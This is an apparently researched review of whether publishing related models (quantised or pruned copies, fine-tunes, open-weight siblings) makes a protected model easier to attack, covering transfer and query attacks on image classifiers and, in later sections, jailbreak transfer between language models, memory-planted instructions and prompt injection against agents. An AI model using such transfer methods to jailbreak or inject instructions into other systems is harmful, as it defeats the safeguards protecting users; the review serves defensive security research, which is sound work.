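# Repeated and Closely Related Model Releases: Does Each One Make Attacks Easier?

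## What counts as a release, and how added exposure is measured

Organisations that build machine-learning models rarely publish just one. They replace a model with an improved version, ship a smaller copy that runs on phones, or fine-tune a model (train it further on new data) for a different job. Each of these is a release, meaning that it gives outsiders either the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs. Related models usually share training data, code or starting weights, so a person who studies one may learn how to attack another. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that publishing a related model makes a protected one easier to fool, while others argue that a provider can plan its versions so that old attacks stop working. Researchers also study what the differences between releases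 reveal, including the data used for an update.

### Adversarial examples, access and transfer

Much of the evidence comes from attacks on classifiers, models that sort inputs into categories such as spam and not spam. An adversarial example is an input that someone altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With images, the change can be too small to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the image classifier GoogLeNet mislabel a photograph by shifting its pixel values by 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

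Their explanation was that many tiny changes add up. A linear model multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, and an attacker moves every input by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × m × n. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 input values, so with m = 0.1 and ε = 0.03 the sum moves by about 9, although no single value has moved by more than 0.03. Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way.

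To find the right direction, an attacker needs some form of access. White-box access means possession of the model's weights. (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, use the term more broadly, for full knowledge of the system including its training data.) With the weights, the attacker can compute the input gradient: the direction in which changing the input raises the model's error, or loss, fastest. Two standard attacks follow it:

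- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step, moving every input value by ε according to the sign of the gradient.
- Projected gradient descent (PGD), the multi-step attack of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the input back inside the permitted range of change.

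PGD is the stronger of the two, especially against models trained to resist attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

Query access is weaker than access to the weights because the attacker sees only outputs and has to estimate the gradient from them. This takes hundreds or thousands of queries per adversarial example, and a provider can limit queries or ban the attacker's account. For this reason, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) concluded in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* that publishing a model's architecture and weights makes strictly stronger attacks possible. They based this on a full-access examination of deployed systems with millions of users.

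An attacker who lacks the target's weights can also use gradients from a surrogate, a model whose weights are available. The attacker prepares adversarial examples on the surrogate, without querying the target, and then submits them to the target. If they fool the target, the attack has transferred. Hybrid attacks use the surrogate's gradient as a first guess and correct it with queries to the target. A better first guess needs fewer corrections, so a close relative of the target is valuable as a surrogate.

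### Release patterns and harms

When a new version replaces an old one, the target of attacks changes. If the provider published the old weights, copies stay in circulation, but they no longer match the deployed model.

The old version often keeps running after a new one is released. Evtimov and colleagues found that some systems process stored model outputs, so they need to run both versions until the new one has produced enough data. Known weaknesses therefore persist for long periods, and an attacker can target whichever version is weaker.

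When a provider puts a compressed copy of a model on users' devices, the attacker's target is the original model on the server rather than the copy. *Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2022) gives the example of a company that screens uploads for explicit images on its servers and also puts a small version of the filter on phones, to save bandwidth and protect privacy. Anyone with a phone can extract the small filter and practise on it without limit. Providers make such copies by quantisation (storing numbers with fewer bits), pruning (removing connections) or distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one's outputs), among other methods. The copy can be functionally identical to the server model, as was the case for on-device models from Amazon's SageMaker Edge service.

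The order is often reversed for fine-tuned variants. The public model comes first, a company adapts it privately, and the attacker has the target's parent model. If two variants of one parent are both public, an outsider can compare them weight by weight.

The harms also differ. Vassilev and colleagues call fooling a classifier an integrity violation. A jailbreak is a prompt that makes a language model produce what its developers trained it to refuse, and their taxonomy puts attacks that get around such protections under a separate heading, misuse. They count two further harms as breaches of privacy. One is inferring training data, for instance by working out whether a particular record was in the training set (membership inference). The other is model extraction, which means recovering information the owner withheld about a model, such as its weights. These harms need not rise or fall together.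 For example, a provider can train a new version to resist earlier adversarial examples, but publishing it beside the old one still gives outsiders two models to compare.

### Why similar models share weaknesses

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a short formula for how much damage a borrowed gradient does. Write g for the target's input gradient at some input and ĝ for the surrogate's. For a small change δ to the input, the target's loss rises by approximately the inner product of δ and g. The attacker cannot see g, so the best available choice is the step of length ε that raises the surrogate's loss most, which points straight along ĝ:

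δ = ε × ĝ / ‖ĝ‖

Substituting this into the inner product gives the effect on the target:

rise in target's loss ≈ ε × ‖g‖ × cos(ĝ, g)

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when following the surrogate's gradient would move the attack in the wrong direction. The surrogate affects the formula only through this cosine, because the length of its gradient cancels out.

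Suppose ε is 0.5 and the target's gradient has length 4. An attacker who holds the target itself has a cosine of 1 and raises the loss by 0.5 × 4 × 1 = 2.0. Using a close relative with a cosine of 0.9 raises it by 1.8, and using a distant model with a cosine of 0.1 raises it by 0.2. A quantised copy computes almost the same function as its original, so its gradients point almost the same way, and a change to the input that raises the loss of one also raises the loss of the other. Hong and colleagues compared models by their outputs, internal activations and input gradients, and found that the input gradients tracked the success of attacks best.

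The other factor, ‖g‖, depends only on the target. A model whose loss changes steeply with its input is easier to attack with examples made on any surrogate. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, which penalises complexity during training, shrinks the gradients and makes a model harder to attack. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports a consistent result from a local simulation with a face-image dataset, where adversarial examples with larger input gradients on the target tended to transfer better, however the researchers made them.

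The derivation assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the step, which holds for small steps, or for larger ones if the loss curves little. The assumption is less likely to hold across a multi-step attack, which recomputes the surrogate's gradient at each new point. In the experiments of *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023), surrogate and target gradients could drift further apart as the steps went on. The formula also uses straight-line distance. For an attack such as FGSM, which limits the change to each input value separately, the exact expression differs, but the result still depends on alignment.

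How well an attack transfers depends on which model serves as the surrogate, as well as on how close the two models are. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), a study of models that spot changes in aerial and satellite images, the largest transfer effect occurred between two networks with the same kind of encoder. It was 26.59 percent in one direction and 12.76 percent in the other. Gradient alignment, which the study did not measure, cannot easily explain that gap on its own, because the cosine between two gradients at a given input is the same whichever model is the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that models trained on adversarial examples to make them robust produce attacks that transfer significantly better than those from ordinary models. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2014, when examples from their ordinary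 network gave the robust one an error rate of 19.6 percent, while examples from the robust network gave the ordinary one 40.9 percent.

### Two games, with and without the release

Hong and colleagues defined the harm from a release as a difference between two games, because a high transfer rate alone does not show that the release caused any; the attacker might have done as well without it.

In Game A the provider trains a server model and gives the attacker query access to it. The attacker takes an ordinary input and tries to turn it into one that the server model misclassifies. The cost is the number of queries. Game B is the same except that the provider also builds a smaller, efficient model and hands over its weights. The attacker may do anything at all with the smaller model, but only the server model has to be fooled and only queries to the server model count. The vulnerability increase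 is then

Pr[attacker succeeds at Game B] − Pr[attacker succeeds at Game A]

The sentence introducing this definition describes a difference in queries, but the formula subtracts probabilities of success. The formula takes precedence, and Hong and colleagues compare query counts when the success rates are similar. Both measures depend on the query budget, which was 4,000 queries per input in their experiments.

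In these games, the server model is fixed, because nobody wants to make the main product worse in order to publish a side product. The provider can change only how it builds the released model, and it only has to keep the release from making the server model easier to attack. It does not have to make the server model robust, which remains an unsolved problem after a decade of work. Training the small model from scratch with different data, code and architecture already meets this goal perfectly, because an attacker could have done the same without the release. However, this is expensive, and the small model tends to be less accurate than one derived from the large model.

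The definition extends to a series of releases. Let P₀ be the attacker's chance of success with no releases, and Pₙ the chance with access to the first n, against the same target and with the same budget. The added exposure of the nth release is Pₙ − Pₙ₋₁. For n = 1, this is the definition above.

Over the whole series, these differences sum to Pₙ − P₀, which can never exceed 1 − P₀. Suppose an attacker succeeds 30 percent of the time with no release, 85 percent with one and 90 percent with two. The first release added 55 points and the second added 5. The second may be just as dangerous as the first, and might have added most of the 55 points if the provider had published it first. A small increment late in a series can therefore mean that the later release is safe, or only that the success rate had little room left to rise. Hong and colleagues likewise note that publishing a single related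 model cannot make things much worse if the server model is trivial to fool from the start. When the success rate is already high, the query count is more informative, because a release may still let an attacker who always succeeds do so with far fewer queries.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) studied Magika, a file-type classifier that Gmail used to route attachments to the right malware scanner. Google had published Magika as open source, with the same weights Gmail was running. An attacker with those weights could mislead the classifier around 90 percent of the time by changing about ten bytes per file. An attacker who instead trained one substitute model succeeded 35 percent of the time.

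The 55-point difference is a rare measurement of added exposure on a system in real use. It measures only the effect of releasing the weights, because the attacker in the 35 percent case still had Magika's published architecture and training code. That attacker had also trained only one substitute model. With many substitutes, the success rate approached that of a direct attack on the target. The same release therefore helps an attacker with few resources much more than one who can train hundreds of models.

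### The relative fooling rate

For transfer attacks, where the attacker sends no queries while preparing them, Hong and colleagues use the relative fooling rate. It is the accuracy the target loses to transferred adversarial examples, divided by the accuracy it loses to adversarial examples made directly on the target:

RFR = (clean accuracy − accuracy under transferred attack) / (clean accuracy − accuracy under direct attack)

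If a model is right on 91 percent of ordinary inputs, 31 percent of transferred adversarial examples and 1 percent of direct ones, the rate is (91 − 31)/(91 − 1), or about 0.67. A value near 1 means the surrogate is almost as useful to an attacker as the target's own weights.

Other work uses simpler measures, and the numbers are not interchangeable. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) defines transferability as 1 minus the target's accuracy on the adversarial examples. The model above scores 0.69 on that measure. If the attack had no effect, the score would still be 0.09, because the model gets 9 percent of ordinary inputs wrong.

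The relative fooling rate removes that error but has two other problems. It is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much damage an attack does. If a robust model loses only five points to a direct attack and the same five to a transferred one, the rate is 1. The rate also doesn't subtract what the attacker could have done without the release. Hong and colleagues trained a network from scratch with the target's architecture but none of its weights, and it already reached 0.66 under PGD on a standard image benchmark. A released model with a rate of 0.7 on the same benchmark would have added very little.

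### What an extra release can and cannot change

If the target and the attacker's budget are fixed, one more release cannot weaken the best possible attack, because the attacker can ignore the new model and do anything that was possible before. The best achievable Pₙ is therefore never lower than the best achievable Pₙ₋₁, so true added exposure is zero or positive.

Measured added exposure can still be negative. Hong and colleagues used Google's AutoML service to build a server model and a downloadable companion. Their query attack fooled the server model 23 percent of the time with no released model and 20 percent of the time with the companion. They could not compute gradients from the download's file format, so they used an approximate reconstruction, and starting from a poor guess can work less well than starting without one. The negative figure applies only to that attack, because a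 cleverer attacker would have noticed that the companion did not help and attacked without it.

Measured values can also overstate the exposure a release adds. Any experiment gives only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve, and the difference between two lower bounds is not itself a lower bound on the true difference. A weak baseline attack therefore makes a release look more harmful than it was.

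The guarantee no longer holds once the target changes, as it usually does with new versions. Suppose an attacker succeeds 60 percent of the time against version 4. The provider then publishes version 5 and switches its service to a protected model derived from it. Against the new target, the attacker succeeds 35 percent of the time using only what was public before, and 50 percent with access to version 5. The release looks harmful if the target is held fixed, since it added 15 points of exposure, but it looks like an improvement if the service is compared before and after, since the attacker's success rate fell by 10 points. Changing the target can have a large effect. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), jailbreaks evolved against one generation of Google's Gemma models drew harmful content from other generations in only 1.4 to 7.9 percent of attempts, compared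 with 12.3 to 33.7 percent from the generation they were evolved against.

For a fixed target, then, only the direction of the effect is settled, not its size. Hong and colleagues studied a provider that releases a single efficient model, and noted that real providers keep updating their models. They left open whether releasing several models with small differences in their parameters raises vulnerability further.

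Under the gradient formula, how much extra surrogates help an attacker depends on how much their errors differ. Suppose each of four surrogates has a cosine of 0.5 with the target, and the parts of their gradients that miss the target point in unrelated directions. Averaging the four gradients cancels much of the error and raises the cosine to about 0.76. In the earlier example, the rise in loss would go from 1.0 to about 1.5. If the four surrogates are near-copies of one another, they have nearly the same errors, and averaging gains almost nothing. The success of many substitutes against Magika fits the first case. Successive updates of one model, with small changes between them, could be much closer to the second.

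Hong and colleagues proposed a defence, similarity-unpairing, in which the provider fine-tunes a model before release so that its gradients no longer match those of the protected model. They left open whether a series of slightly different releases would be enough to break this defence, even without a stronger attack method.

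## The case that a related release makes the main model easier to fool

The case against a provider releasing a small copy of its private model is that the copy gives attackers a better surrogate than any outsider could build. An outsider usually has to guess at the private model's training data, code and architecture. A published copy removes that guesswork because it inherits what the original learned. The 2022 experiments by Hong and colleagues are still the most direct evidence for this argument.

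### How the 2022 experiments worked

Hong and colleagues studied 19 pairs of image classifiers. Each pair had a large server model, which was the target, and a smaller model of the kind a provider might put on phones. They made the smaller models in six ways:

- Quantisation stored the target's weights and activations as 8-bit integers, which cut the model to a quarter of its size.
- Pruning stopped when accuracy began to suffer, which left about half of the connections.
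- Distillation produced two smaller networks, a ResNet18 and a NASNet.
- Architecture search used a compact design that a search program had found, and trained it from scratch.
- Manual design used compact networks that engineers had drawn up (MobileNetV2 and SqueezeNet), also trained from scratch.
- Sub-network extraction cut smaller networks out of a "once-for-all" network, which its developers train so that parts of it work on their own.

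The images came from two standard collections, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in 10 categories) and ImageNet (larger ones in 1,000 categories). In each run, the attacker tried to alter 1,000 test images without changing any pixel value by more than 8/255 or exceeding the limit of 4,000 queries per image.

For the query attacks they used P-RGF, an existing hybrid of queries and a surrogate. Without a surrogate, an attacker has to measure the target's input gradient by trial. The attacker nudges the image x a small distance σ in some direction u, sends it to the target, and sees how much the loss L changes:

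slope along u ≈ (L(x + σu) − L(x)) / σ

Repeating this for several directions and weighting each by its slope gives an estimate of the gradient. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the gradient. An estimate from ten random directions has a cosine with the true gradient of only about √(10/3,072), or 0.06. P-RGF therefore tilts its trial directions towards the surrogate's gradient, whose cosine with the true gradient may already be 0.9 if the surrogate is a close relative of the target.

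### What the attacker gained

The CIFAR-10 target was a ResNet50, a widely used image network, and it classified 91 percent of ordinary images correctly. The table gives Hong and colleagues' results for each surrogate, with the relative fooling rate under PGD in the last column.

| Attacker's surrogate | Average queries | Success | Relative fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,047 | 28% | – |
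| Independently trained ResNet50 | 864 | 82% | 0.66 |
| Quantised copy | 14 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Pruned copy | 15 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Distilled ResNet18 | 752 | 85% | 0.70 |
| Distilled NASNet | 1,713 | 62% | 0.40 |
| NASNet from scratch | 1,486 | 67% | 0.46 |
| MobileNetV2 from scratch | 656 | 87% | 0.72 |
| SqueezeNet from scratch | 1,508 | 67% | 0.45 |

The quantised copy was as useful to the attacker as the target itself, and attacks took about 14 queries with either one. P-RGF sends its queries in batches of ten, so most of these attacks must have ended after one or two batches.

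How much the quantised copy helped the attacker depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Compared with having no surrogate, it raised the success rate by 72 points. Compared with training a surrogate independently, it raised the rate by only 18 points, but it also cut the number of queries by a factor of about 60. The second comparison is fairer to the provider, but it may understate the added exposure, because the independent ResNet50 had the target's architecture and was trained on the same public dataset. Someone attacking a company's private spam filter would have neither advantage, and would probably succeed less than 82 percent of the time.

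The query averages are consistent with counting every failed attack as the full 4,000 queries. With no surrogate, the 72 percent of attacks that failed would then account for 2,880 of the 3,047 queries, and each successful attack would have taken about 600. With the independent surrogate, a successful attack would have taken about 175. The quantised copy still greatly reduces the number of queries an attacker needs, but by less than the ratio of 3,047 to 14 suggests.

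Quantisation gave similar results on ImageNet. The attacker succeeded 38 percent of the time with no surrogate (2,559 queries), 87 percent with an independent ResNet50 (650 queries) and 100 percent with a quantised copy (12 queries). For pruning, the paper's tables conflict. The main table gives 88 percent success and 601 queries, hardly better than the independent model, while a later table gives 100 percent and 12.2 queries. The main table's result also varied widely between runs. Pruning clearly made the CIFAR-10 target easier to fool, but the ImageNet evidence is too inconsistent to show whether it has the same effect there.

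Some of the clearest results came from sub-networks, which share the large network's weights, so a provider that publishes one reveals part of the target. An attacker with no surrogate succeeded 34 percent of the time against the full once-for-all network. Using an unrelated MobileNetV2 as the surrogate raised the success rate to 67 percent, with an average of 1,388 queries. With any of six sub-networks as the surrogate, the attacker succeeded at least 98 percent of the time and needed between 22 and 122 queries.

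Hong and colleagues also tested whether adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) would protect a ResNet50 target. It made every attack harder, but the model's accuracy on ordinary images fell to 80 percent. An attacker with no surrogate fooled the robust model 23 percent of the time, and one with an independently trained surrogate did so 49 percent of the time. An attacker with a quantised copy succeeded 64 percent of the time, as often as one with the target itself.

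### Why cheap copies expose more

The methods that took the provider the least effort kept the most of the target model. Quantisation only rounds the weights, and pruning leaves about half of them unchanged. Distillation trains the new model on the target's outputs but copies none of its weights, and a network trained from scratch takes nothing directly from the target. Attacks were generally more successful when the released model kept more of the target. A distilled ResNet18 was barely more useful to the attacker than an independent ResNet50, and distillation into NASNet, whose design differs more from the target's, gave the attacker no advantage.

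Because the sub-networks all draw on one set of weights, Hong and colleagues could study the effect of architecture separately. The sub-networks can differ in the number of layers per block, the width of each layer and the size of its filters, and the sum of these differences gives a rough distance from the full network. As the distance grew, the average number of queries rose from 13 to 122. The relative fooling rate fell from 1.00 to 0.65 under FGSM, the single-step attack, but only to 0.95 under PGD. A different architecture therefore does little to stop a strong attack if the weights are shared.

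Hong and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between security and the effort of building the small model, and they add that more accurate techniques cause more exposure. But exposure is less closely tied to accuracy than to effort. A MobileNetV2 they trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 matched the target's 91.6 percent accuracy, yet it helped the attacker only about as much as an independent ResNet50 did. On ImageNet, though, the compact networks trained from scratch were all less accurate than the target, by about 4 to 25 points. On harder tasks, a provider that trains the small model from scratch for safety may therefore have to accept lower accuracy as well as the extra training.

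Input gradients predicted which releases would be dangerous better than outputs or activations did. When the average cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over 1,000 images fell below about 0.4, surrogates became much less useful, with relative fooling rates of 0.1 to 0.25 under FGSM and 0.3 to 0.8 under PGD.

Two accurate classifiers will agree on most ordinary images simply by getting them right, so comparing their outputs reveals little about how each one reacts when somebody alters the image, which is what the input gradient measures. Comparing activations by cosine similarity requires two lists of the same length, but just before the final layer, the CIFAR-10 ResNets produce 256 values and MobileNetV2 produces 1,024. Even two networks of the same design, trained separately, can learn the same features in a different order, and then the cosine similarity is near zero.

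A provider can compute gradient similarity before a release, since it has both models. The measurements come from one target and a few surrogates, so the 0.4 threshold may not apply to other models.

### Two commercial services

Hong and colleagues then tried the attack on two cloud services that train a server model and a matching on-device model for customers. The attack succeeded nearly 100 percent of the time on Amazon's SageMaker Edge, with fewer than 20 queries. The server and on-device models differed only in quantisation and in the software that ran them, so this test repeated the quantised-copy experiment on a commercial product.

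The result for Google's AutoML was much weaker. The downloaded companion model gave the query attack no advantage. In transfer attacks, it had a relative fooling rate of 0.14 under FGSM, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 for six surrogates that did not come from Google's service. Under PGD, its rate was 0.10, no better than the other surrogates.

This is partly because the attackers had only an approximate reconstruction of the download. The server was also harder to attack with any surrogate. None of the six surrogates exceeded 0.13 against Google's server, while an independent ResNet50 had reached 0.66 under PGD in the main experiment. The server returned only the predicted category, without the confidence scores that help an attacker measure a slope. It also accepted only whole-number pixel values, so rounding erased some of the finer changes.

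The AutoML result is therefore weak evidence that the companion was safe. It does show that a release can be less useful to an attacker in practice than in a laboratory, at least until someone recovers the weights properly. On SageMaker Edge, the attacker faced no such obstacles and effectively had the target model.

### Does the argument extend to language models?

As Hong and colleagues concede, a release adds little if the target is already easy to fool. But some recent language models are hard to fool, which leaves more room for a release to do harm. In *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026), seven existing jailbreak methods succeeded between 4 and 43 percent of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 0 percent of the time on GPT-5. The study's best new method succeeded 19 percent of the time on GPT-5.

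No study seems to have tested whether attacks prepared on a provider's quantised or pruned language model work better against the full model than attacks prepared on an independent surrogate. Researchers have instead studied how the similarity between public models affects how well jailbreaks transfer between them.

*Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) is the largest of these studies. The researchers gave 10,329 jailbreak prompts to 20 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, and compared all 380 ordered pairs of models. To measure similarity, they fed 10,000 harmless prompts to each model and recorded its internal activations. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the most similar activations in that model, then checked how many of these neighbours two models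 shared. This measure does not depend on the length of the activation lists or the order of features, so it avoids both problems that Hong and colleagues had with activations.

Attacks never transferred weakly between highly similar models. They also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs, so similarity was sufficient for transfer but not necessary. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell and colleagues did not test input gradients, so their result does not show which measure would best predict jailbreaks. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) also looks for the cause of transfer in activations, and treats gradient similarity as an explanation that came from research on images.

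In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues collected a target model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and trained a model from another family to imitate them. In one pair, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, jailbreaks prepared on the imitator worked better on the target than jailbreaks prepared on the same model before this training. Outsiders can therefore build a better surrogate using only query access, so an official release adds less exposure than it would if only the provider could supply a close one.

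Distillation may not close the whole gap. Distilling one model into another from the same family hardly changed their similarity, and Angell and colleagues suggest that such models are already close because they share training data or one was distilled from the other. If so, a provider's own small model already has a similarity to the main model that an outsider would have to work to create.

### Open-weight siblings of closed models

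Several companies sell access to their strongest models and publish the weights of smaller, related models. In August 2025 OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes tests of whether someone could fine-tune the larger one into a serious biological or cyber threat, and whether its release would advance the biological capabilities of open models. The tests do not measure how much the released model helps someone attack OpenAI's closed models.

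*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. The study took 40 jailbreaks that had fully succeeded on gpt-oss-120b and replayed them, unchanged, on five closed models. The success rates, counting answers that a judge model scored at least 4 out of 5 for harm, were:

| Closed target | Developer | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 90% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 70% |
| Gemini-3-flash | Google | 70% |
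| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 15% |

GPT-5 and Gemini had the same rate, but GPT-5's should have been higher if its relation to gpt-oss were the deciding factor. Differences in safety training could explain the whole pattern. The experiment also had no control that tested jailbreaks from an unrelated open model on the same five targets, so it cannot show how much exposure gpt-oss added.

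The same study does make this comparison among open models, and jailbreaks transferred better between the related ones. Against gpt-oss-120b, jailbreaks from gpt-oss-20b succeeded 24 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for those from a Llama model and 2 percent for those from a Qwen model. Against gpt-oss-20b, jailbreaks from gpt-oss-120b succeeded 72 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for those from the Llama model and 16 percent for those from the Qwen model. The gaps are large, but the relationship between the models may not be the only cause. Both gpt-oss models were harder to jailbreak than the other two, so attacks that worked on one of them may have been stronger to begin with.

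The evidence on Google's models is thinner. In *New Wide-Net-Casting Jailbreak Attacks Risk Large Models*, Xiang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained image-based jailbreaks on open models that accept both pictures and text, then tried them on closed ones. They chose Gemma 3 as the surrogate for Gemini 1.5 Pro because Google built both on the same research. For closed models from two Chinese developers, they used open models from the same companies. They had no related model for GPT-4o, so they used MiniGPT-4, an unrelated one. Their best method succeeded 46 percent of the time on Gemini, 51 and 61 percent on the two Chinese models, and 55 percent on GPT-4o.

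The sibling pairs thus did no better as a group than the unrelated pair, and Gemini was the least exposed of the four. This comparison is weak evidence because the targets may differ in how well they resist attack. Xiang and colleagues report that their matched pairs beat random pairings of the same models, which would be better evidence, but they give no figures.

A shared component may matter more for attack transfer than a shared brand. Many multimodal models process images with the public encoder CLIP or a similar one. In *Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), attacks prepared on CLIP transferred best, although attacks prepared on other encoders also worked. A shared family name alone does little to guarantee that attacks transfer, as the low transfer rates between generations in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment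 Across Gemma Generations* also suggest.

### Siblings that offer only query access

A provider can make its main model easier to attack without publishing any weights, because attackers can practise on a smaller sibling offered through a paid interface. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) tested attacks that plant instructions in an AI agent's long-term memory. The researchers tuned the attacks on GPT-5-mini and reused them unchanged on GPT-5. How well the attacks carried over depended on the memory system. The success rate fell from 80 percent on the small model to 70 percent on the large one when the agent retrieved old material by search, from 60 to 35 percent when it kept its history in the model's context, and from 85 percent to zero when it used a system called Mem0. The researchers did not also tune the attacks on an unrelated model, so the results don't show whether practising on a sibling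 works better.

*Climbing the Hill* (Yin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The team trained an attacking model by trial and error, which works only if some attempts succeed. Training it directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, a robust OpenAI model, produced no successes. When it practised first on the much weaker GPT-5-nano, it succeeded against Terra within ten tries only 1.6 percent of the time. Adding GPT-5.6-Luna, a sibling of Terra with intermediate strength, between the two raised this to 45.0 percent.

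In this case, access to one more model turned a failed attack into a useful one, even though the attacker never saw any weights. But the result may have more to do with Luna's strength than with its model family, because practising on GPT-4o-mini, also from OpenAI, gave almost no help against Luna. Every practice model in these comparisons was OpenAI's, so Yin and colleagues cannot say whether an equally robust model from another company would have worked as well. The finished attacker also worked on five models from other developers, with success rates from 21.8 to 95.4 percent. Its success rate on GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model it had not practised on, was 47.3 percent, well within that range.

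## The case that new versions can be built to resist attacks on old ones

Hong and colleagues kept the target model fixed and studied how a related release affects attacks on it, but a provider can also change the target. An attack prepared on an old model works on its replacement only if both models fail on the same inputs, so a replacement that is equally accurate but fails on different inputs should resist the attack. Researchers have tried to build such replacements, mostly for image classifiers whose weights have leaked.

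### Moving-target defence

Moving-target defence comes from network and software security, where defenders randomise details such as port numbers and memory addresses so that attackers cannot rely on what worked before. Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, applied it to devices that classify images from their cameras. Their system made several altered copies of a base model, retrained them and let them vote on each input. It replaced the copies whenever the device was idle.

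Amich and Eshete (2021), in *Morphence*, argued that a model that never changes gives attackers unlimited time to probe it, and that an adversarial example that works once will keep working. Their system replaces the single model with a pool of ten:

1. It adds random noise to a base model's weights ten times, which gives ten different copies.
2. It retrains each copy on its own altered set of the training images, for example rotated or shifted ones. This restores accuracy and makes the copies less alike.
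3. It trains some of the copies on adversarial examples as well.

Every input goes to all ten models, and the system returns the most confident answer. The system replaces the pool with a new one after a set number of queries (1,000 in the experiments).

The provider cannot make this limit as low as it likes, because it has to build pools faster than it uses them up. If K pools are waiting, a query takes T_q seconds and a new pool takes T_n seconds to build, the query limit Q must satisfy

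K × Q × T_q > T_n

If five pools are waiting, each query takes 10 milliseconds and a new pool takes an hour to build, then each pool has to last for more than 72,000 queries. That could be enough for many attacks that need a few hundred queries each.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Morphence outperformed a single adversarially trained model by about 55 percent on average under attack. On CIFAR-10, its advantage was about 41 percent against C&W, a slower and stronger attack than FGSM. But against FGSM and a query attack, Morphence did only about as well as the single model, even with eight of its ten copies trained on adversarial examples, so changing the model under attack added little to adversarial training. For FGSM and C&W, the attacker had the weights of the base model but not those of the pool in use, so these results measure how well attacks transfer from a parent model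 to its altered copies.

In *Morphence-2.0*, Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022) added a detector that sends suspicious inputs to the adversarially trained copies and ordinary inputs to the others. They also note that models made from the same base usually share adversarial examples, and that retraining them on the original data leaves them too similar to the base. Many ordinary updates start from an existing model in this way.

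### How different a replacement has to be

*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a provider switches to another model of nearly equal accuracy. Providers often have several such models left over from development, so switching may not require retraining.

Their argument starts with a simple limit. Take a set of inputs that an attacker has altered to fool the old model. The two models' error rates on this set can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they give different answers:

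|new model's error − old model's error| ≤ share of attacked inputs on which they disagree

If the old model gets 90 percent of the attacked inputs wrong and the new one gives a different answer on 5 percent of them, the new one must get at least 85 percent wrong. The new model therefore has to answer differently to resist these attacks, but a different answer can still be wrong when there are more than two categories.

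For linear models, Hsu and colleagues derived a result similar to the gradient formula. An attack of size η on the old model reduces the new model's margin (how far an input lies on the correct side of the boundary) by η × ‖w‖ × cos(w, w_old), where w and w_old are the new and old models' weights. If the two boundaries are parallel, the cosine is 1 and the attack keeps its full effect, so a replacement has to turn the boundary rather than only shift it.

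In experiments with small decision trees, Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree and tested the others on the same altered inputs. Trees whose predictions differed more from the best tree's were generally more accurate on these inputs. However, publishing many different models reveals more about their training data.

### Recovering after a leak

*Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) considers a provider whose private model has leaked, perhaps through a server break-in. Collecting new training data may be impractical, since one of the datasets used in the paper, of skin lesions, took 20 years to assemble. With the proposed system, Neo, the provider replaces the leaked model with a new version and adds a filter meant to detect attacks computed on the old one.

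Neo trains each version from scratch on the original data plus secret extra images. For instance, the provider could add pictures of stop signs to the "cat" category of an image classifier. In practice, an image generator supplies a different set of extra images for each category and version. The new model gives almost the same answers on ordinary images as earlier versions, but its loss changes differently as an attacker alters those images.

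The filter exploits the fact that an attacker's optimisation fits the leaked model too closely. For an input x, it takes the label y that the new version predicts and computes

Δ(x) = the largest value, over all leaked versions, of (new version's loss on x and y − leaked version's loss on x and y)

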